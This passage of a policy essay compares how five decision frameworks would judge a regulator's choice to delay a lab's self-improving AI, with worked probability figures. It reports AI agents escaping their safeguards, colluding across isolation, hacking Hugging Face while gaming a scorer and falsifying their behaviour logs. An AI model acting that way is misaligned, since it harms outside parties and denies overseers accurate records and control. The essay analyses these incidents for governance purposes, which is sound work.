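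The attack on Hugging Face showed why reporting matters. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Prompt reports would give the AI Office evidence that forecasts cannot, if it has enough staff to investigate them.

### California's smaller threshold

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Jackson and colleagues describe the law as requiring developers of the most advanced models to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, assess their models against them, and publish the assessments along with their plans for reducing that risk. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

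SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The forecasting studies set the threshold at the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times as many. The lower threshold makes the law easier to defend to legislators and others who doubt that AI could kill millions. The 2026 expert panel also considered the larger catastrophe far less likely than a disaster that kills 50 people.

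The law can still help against the larger danger, because any AI system able to kill a tenth of humanity could also kill 50 people. But safeguards that stop a criminal from using AI to poison a building may do nothing against a system that deceives its own developer. Someone has to judge whether such deception is realistic enough to assess, and a developer that considers it far-fetched has little reason to look for it.

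## One decision judged by each approach

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model much stronger than its earlier ones and asks a government regulator for permission to start using it immediately to help build its successors. The regulator can approve the request, refuse it or make the laboratory wait. She has test results for earlier models, which were mostly good, though some of those models could tell a test from real use. She also knows of one serious incident, when an earlier model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold.

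The regulator is imaginary, but the incident has a precedent. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model did the same thing, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

### The proposal to wait

Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI helping build better AI. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei thinks models can't yet build their successors without people, but might be able to soon.

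On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one signatory, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. The letter gives the regulator a reason to want the power to order a delay, but no advice on when to use it.

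*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the speed limit would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

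A waiting period limits how often AI can improve its successors. If every new model has to wait 90 days before it helps develop the next, there can be at most four rounds of improvement a year. A 60-day wait allows up to six rounds, and a 14-day wait up to 26. Training also takes time, so a 14-day wait may hardly matter until training becomes much faster.

The laboratory could keep using its older models during the wait. Suppose its researchers work twice as fast with the older models as with none, and three times as fast with the new one. In 90 days with the older models, they would do as much as in 60 days with the new one. The wait would therefore delay their work by 30 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by less than five.

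The regulator asks five people for advice. They rely on Beck, Jasanoff and other writers, who were discussing different cases, so each adviser has to infer what those writers' arguments imply for this one.

### Who would answer for the harm?

A reader of Beck would ask who would answer for the harm if a successor model proved dangerous. Blame could be spread as widely as it was for the pesticides in mothers' milk. The new model might help design a second model, which helps design a third that causes the harm. The laboratory could then point to its permit, the regulator could point to the tests, and the testers could say they had examined a different model.

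Amodei's plan deals with part of this problem. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Beck's reader welcomes the first point but finds the second inadequate, because a company that took reasonable care and still caused a disaster might owe nothing.

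Beck denied that anyone is an expert on risk, so an adviser guided by his work would want parliament to decide how much danger people should accept, and the regulator to apply that decision. The adviser would accept the tests, the internet incident and insurers' refusals to cover AI as evidence, but would give little weight to the laboratory's own estimate of the danger.

The likely recommendation is to refuse until the laboratory shows that it could contain and delete a dangerous successor, and says who would pay for any damage. A 90-day wait alone wouldn't be enough, since it would end even if nobody had learned anything. Good evidence of containment would reverse the refusal, and so might evidence that refusing would lead to a worse irreversible loss, for instance by letting a careless rival take the lead. Beck set no standard for either kind of evidence, so the refusal could last indefinitely.

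### What is the wait for?

A reader of Jasanoff asks what the wait is for and who chose its length. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. A hospital manager might want to use the time to prepare for cyberattacks, and another country might want to be consulted before the laboratory went ahead.

Amodei also runs a company that would have to obey the rule. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they regulate. The 1,200 signatories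 know a great deal about AI, but they all work for companies that build it. Jasanoff's reader would ask what people outside the industry would have proposed, but wouldn't reject the plan because of who proposed it.

This adviser would therefore admit evidence from dissenting staff, outside testers and people who run essential services. A public authority would decide, but would have to answer objections in writing. The adviser would probably recommend a 90-day wait with a timetable, so that the discussion has to end. The laboratory could publish its plan and test results by day 15, critics could respond by day 45, and the authority could decide by day 90.

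The adviser would come to oppose permission if the laboratory withheld important records, or if the hearing found a safer way to get the same benefits, such as a narrow tool for medical research. The wait could end early if outsiders with full access found nothing the laboratory had missed and the people exposed to the danger accepted the reason for it. Ninety days is long enough to question one plan, but probably too short to decide whether a society wants self-improving AI at all. Since every new model would bring another wait, that larger discussion could continue across hearings.

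### What difference would the wait make?

The expected-value analyst asks how much the wait would raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices affect the odds. The analyst agrees, so a general p(doom) isn't much help with this decision.

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes capability restraint from safety progress and risk evaluation. The analyst infers that restraint is useful mainly because it gives people time for the other two. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* similarly suggests that slower development could give people time to secure biology laboratories and make AI systems safer.

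Here is a calculation with invented figures, in which a catastrophe means human extinction. Let *p* be the chance that using the new model immediately leads to one. Suppose that 90 days of testing and repairs would prevent one in five such catastrophes, but that the wait adds 0.05 percentage points of risk because a careless rival might get ahead. The wait reduces the total risk if

0.2 × p > 0.05%,

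or if *p* is above 0.25%.

The analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that the laboratory's controls are weak, in which case *p* is 1%. If the controls are sound, it is 0.05%. The average is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.05% = 0.24%.

This is just below the threshold, so the analyst would recommend saying yes. But if every laboratory in the country had to wait, rivals would gain less, and the added risk might fall to 0.02 points. The threshold would then be 0.1%, and the analyst would recommend waiting. On these figures, how many laboratories must obey the rule matters more than the exact probability.

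Making every laboratory wait would reduce the risk by 0.028 percentage points, saving an expected 2.3 million lives or so if we count only people alive today. It would also delay useful inventions by about 30 days. Roughly five million people die each month, so the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented only if those inventions could prevent nearly half of all deaths. Counting future generations would strengthen both the case for making every laboratory wait and the case against making only this one wait, since that would add slightly more risk than it removed.

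The analyst would accept tests, incidents, forecasts and informed guesses as evidence, giving weaker evidence less weight. The regulator would then decide from the best available estimate. Evidence that testing finds few faults would reverse the recommendation to make everyone wait. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risk very small. The analyst's assumption that three months of work would prevent one catastrophe in five needs evidence too. If the regulator would approve on day 90 whatever the tests found, the only benefit of waiting would be whatever the laboratory repaired on its own.

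### How far behind are the rivals?

A fellow regulator who uses maximin advises her by comparing the worst realistic outcome of each choice. If she says yes, the laboratory might build a successor that nobody can control. If she says wait, a careless rival might build one first. When both outcomes are equally bad, maximin can't decide between the choices, so the adviser wants to know how far behind the rivals are.

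Amodei writes that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). According to Parekh, he also says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A 90-day wait by one company could therefore give an American rival the lead. If every American company had to wait, their ranking could stay the same, and a single wait would not use up their lead over China.

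The maximin regulator therefore recommends a wait for every laboratory in the country, imposed by an authority that can enforce it. The companies might accept this. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. But repeated waits would shrink the lead over foreign rivals. At the invented research speeds, a rival that worked as fast and never waited would gain 30 days per model and close a six-month gap after six models. A lasting speed limit would therefore need international cooperation, which both Amodei and the letter's signatories want.

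This adviser would accept as evidence findings about what the systems can do and how close the rivals are, but not estimates of p(doom). Good evidence that a careless foreign laboratory was less than 90 days behind would restore the tie. The adviser might then suggest letting the new model do a few research tasks under supervision.

Maximin also makes it hard to end the wait. On day 91 the worst outcome of saying yes is the same as before, unless the tests have ruled it out. To avoid renewing the wait forever, the regulator would have to name in advance the abilities that a takeover requires, and let the laboratory go ahead if the model lacks at least one of them.

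### What would break, and who could repair it?

The advocate of resilience asks what would fail if the model misbehaved, and how quickly people could repair it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes his idea that the outside world slows AI down. For example, a self-driving car has to meet real failures to learn from them, and people may not want to be guinea pigs. The advocate infers that a stronger model in a laboratory won't transform the world overnight.

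The likely recommendation is therefore to say yes, provided the laboratory isolates the model, records what it does and reports incidents promptly. Governments would also pay for better defences. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic similarly calls for investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". Such defences would still help if the danger came from a rival. The people who run power grids, hospitals and computer networks would make many of the decisions, since they know what they can repair.

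The advocate might accept a short wait if the laboratory used it to fix known weaknesses. Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks, and Amodei reported that the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, or how many Anthropic would have found anyway, but it suggests there is plenty to fix.

Narayanan's speed limit may be weaker for AI research than for self-driving cars, because a model can run many experiments on the company's own computers without waiting for customers. METR's finding that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's speed should therefore worry the advocate. If defenders needed 60 days to fix the weaknesses that each new model could exploit, and a new model arrived every 30 days, they would fall further behind with each release. Evidence that this was happening would change the answer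 from yes to wait.

### After a break-in

Now suppose that, before the regulator decides, the laboratory's agents break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated program was scoring them, and some joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

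The agents were cheating on a test, not trying to take control of society. But the incident showed that agents could cooperate in ways their developer hadn't intended and do harm outside the laboratory, even before the company had released anything.

The expected-value analyst can calculate how much to change the estimate. Suppose that such a break-in has a 60% chance of happening in a year if the laboratory's controls are weak, and a 10% chance if they are sound. The chance that the controls are weak then rises from 20% to

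(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

This raises *p* from 0.24% to 0.62%, well above the 0.25% threshold, so the analyst now recommends waiting, even if only this laboratory waits. Someone who thinks break-ins are common even at careful laboratories, with a 40% chance each year, would raise *p* only to about 0.31%. This still changes the advice, but only because the original estimate was so close to the threshold.

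The advocate of resilience also changes the recommendation from "yes" to "wait", because a slow rollout can't prevent harm during testing. The advocate would let the laboratory go ahead once it had repaired its isolation and outsiders had tried to break it. The advocate would still oppose a long ban, because people could investigate the July attack and recover from it.

Beck's reader has already recommended refusal, so the break-in doesn't change the advice. It supports Beck's complaint that outsiders become part of an experiment they never agreed to, but not his complaint about untraceable harm. OpenAI disclosed the attack ten days after it began, and Hugging Face knew whom to blame. OpenAI could also pay for ordinary damage of this kind.

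Jasanoff's reader still wants a hearing, but with stricter rules about access to records. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information from METR's account. METR stated that it had disclosed every removal important to its conclusions. The investigators also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. They acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their judgements during drafting, but they stood by their conclusions.

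One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that the law should perhaps require an investigation once an incident is serious enough, and give investigators the same access and independence as US transport accident investigators. Jasanoff's reader would make such investigations a condition of any permit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself has asked companies to record incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

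The break-in changes the maximin regulator's position least, because the worst outcome of approval is as bad as before and the regulator already considered it realistic. The break-in also makes it more plausible that a careless rival could lose control of its agents, which strengthens the case for including every laboratory.

### After a quiet year

Instead of a break-in, suppose that the regulator postpones her decision and a year passes without any reported incident. On the analyst's figures, weak controls have a 40% chance of producing a year without a break-in, and sound ones a 90% chance. The chance that the controls are weak falls from 20% to

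(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%,

and *p* falls from 0.24% to 0.145%. The analyst would still say yes if only this laboratory had to wait, and would still recommend the wait if the rule covered everyone. The break-in multiplied the estimate by about 2.6, while the quiet year divides it by less than two.

Even this reduction may be too large. The calculation assumes that weak controls would often be noticed, but a stronger model might be better at hiding its actions. Some agents in July tried to alter the records of their own behaviour. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If a quiet year were equally likely with weak and sound controls, observing one would leave the estimate at 0.24%.

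A year without a break-in is also evidence about the models people used that year. If 100,000 agents complete their tasks without one, statisticians can be 95% confident that the break-in rate is below about three in 100,000, provided that the runs are independent and investigators would notice any break-in. That limit doesn't apply to a much stronger model doing different work, however many runs the earlier models complete without a break-in.

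The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence. If someone thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, a year without one lowers the probability of the 1% figure only from 50% to 49.75%. The change is small because, even at 1%, 99 years in 100 would pass without a catastrophe.

The regulator should also ask whether incidents went unreported. METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, so a sudden absence of reports might mean better controls or worse reporting. She could check by having testers stage harmless incidents without warning the laboratory's monitoring staff. If the staff caught 95 out of 100, the quiet year would be better evidence about incidents of that kind, but not about kinds the testers hadn't thought of.

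Beck's reader would barely change their view, because a clean record doesn't show that anyone could contain or compensate for the worst failure. Jasanoff's reader would ask employees and outsiders whether they had also seen a quiet year, and might agree to a shorter hearing if they had. The maximin regulator would change nothing unless the year's tests showed that the new model lacked an ability it would need to take control. The advocate of resilience would be more willing to say yes, especially if institutions had used the year to improve their defences, though a year without failures would also have given those institutions less to learn from.

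### Agreements and differences

All five advisers could support a short wait with outside testing, though Beck's reader would want more and the advocate of resilience would want it to have a definite purpose. The regulator can end a wait at any time, but she can't make people forget what they learned from building a successor. A wait isn't fully reversible either, because the laboratory may never regain a lead it loses.

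In the table, Beck's concern for people not yet born comes from his own work, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view that those who restrict freedom should justify it comes from theirs. Most of the other entries are inferences about this case.

| | Reader of Beck | Reader of Jasanoff | Expected-value analyst | Maximin regulator | Advocate of resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree: reversible steps** | Yes, because some losses are beyond compensation | Yes, while the laboratory can still change its plans | Yes, if learning could change the decision | Yes, if rivals also wait | Yes, if people use the time for repairs |
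| **Agree: outside scrutiny** | Yes, so that the company doesn't define the danger alone | Yes, including by people who aren't AI experts | Yes, to improve the estimates | Yes, to find out which abilities the model has | Yes, to find weaknesses |
| **Agree: incident reporting** | Yes, to establish who is responsible | Yes, to compare explanations | Yes, to update the probabilities | Yes, to identify realistic threats | Yes, to repair and learn |
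| **Differ: burden of proof** | On the laboratory | The hearing decides what counts as proof | On neither side; the best estimate decides | On the laboratory, once the worst case is realistic | On whoever wants to restrict the laboratory |
| **Differ: far-future lives** | Harm to people not yet born matters, but not as a sum | A matter for public debate | Analysts disagree, and it can change the size of the stakes | Unnecessary if extinction is already the worst outcome | Plays little part |
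| **Differ: when to stop waiting** | When the laboratory can contain the harm and someone will answer for it | At the deadline, after the regulator has answered objections | When more waiting would do more harm than good | When tests rule out the worst outcome | When the repairs work |
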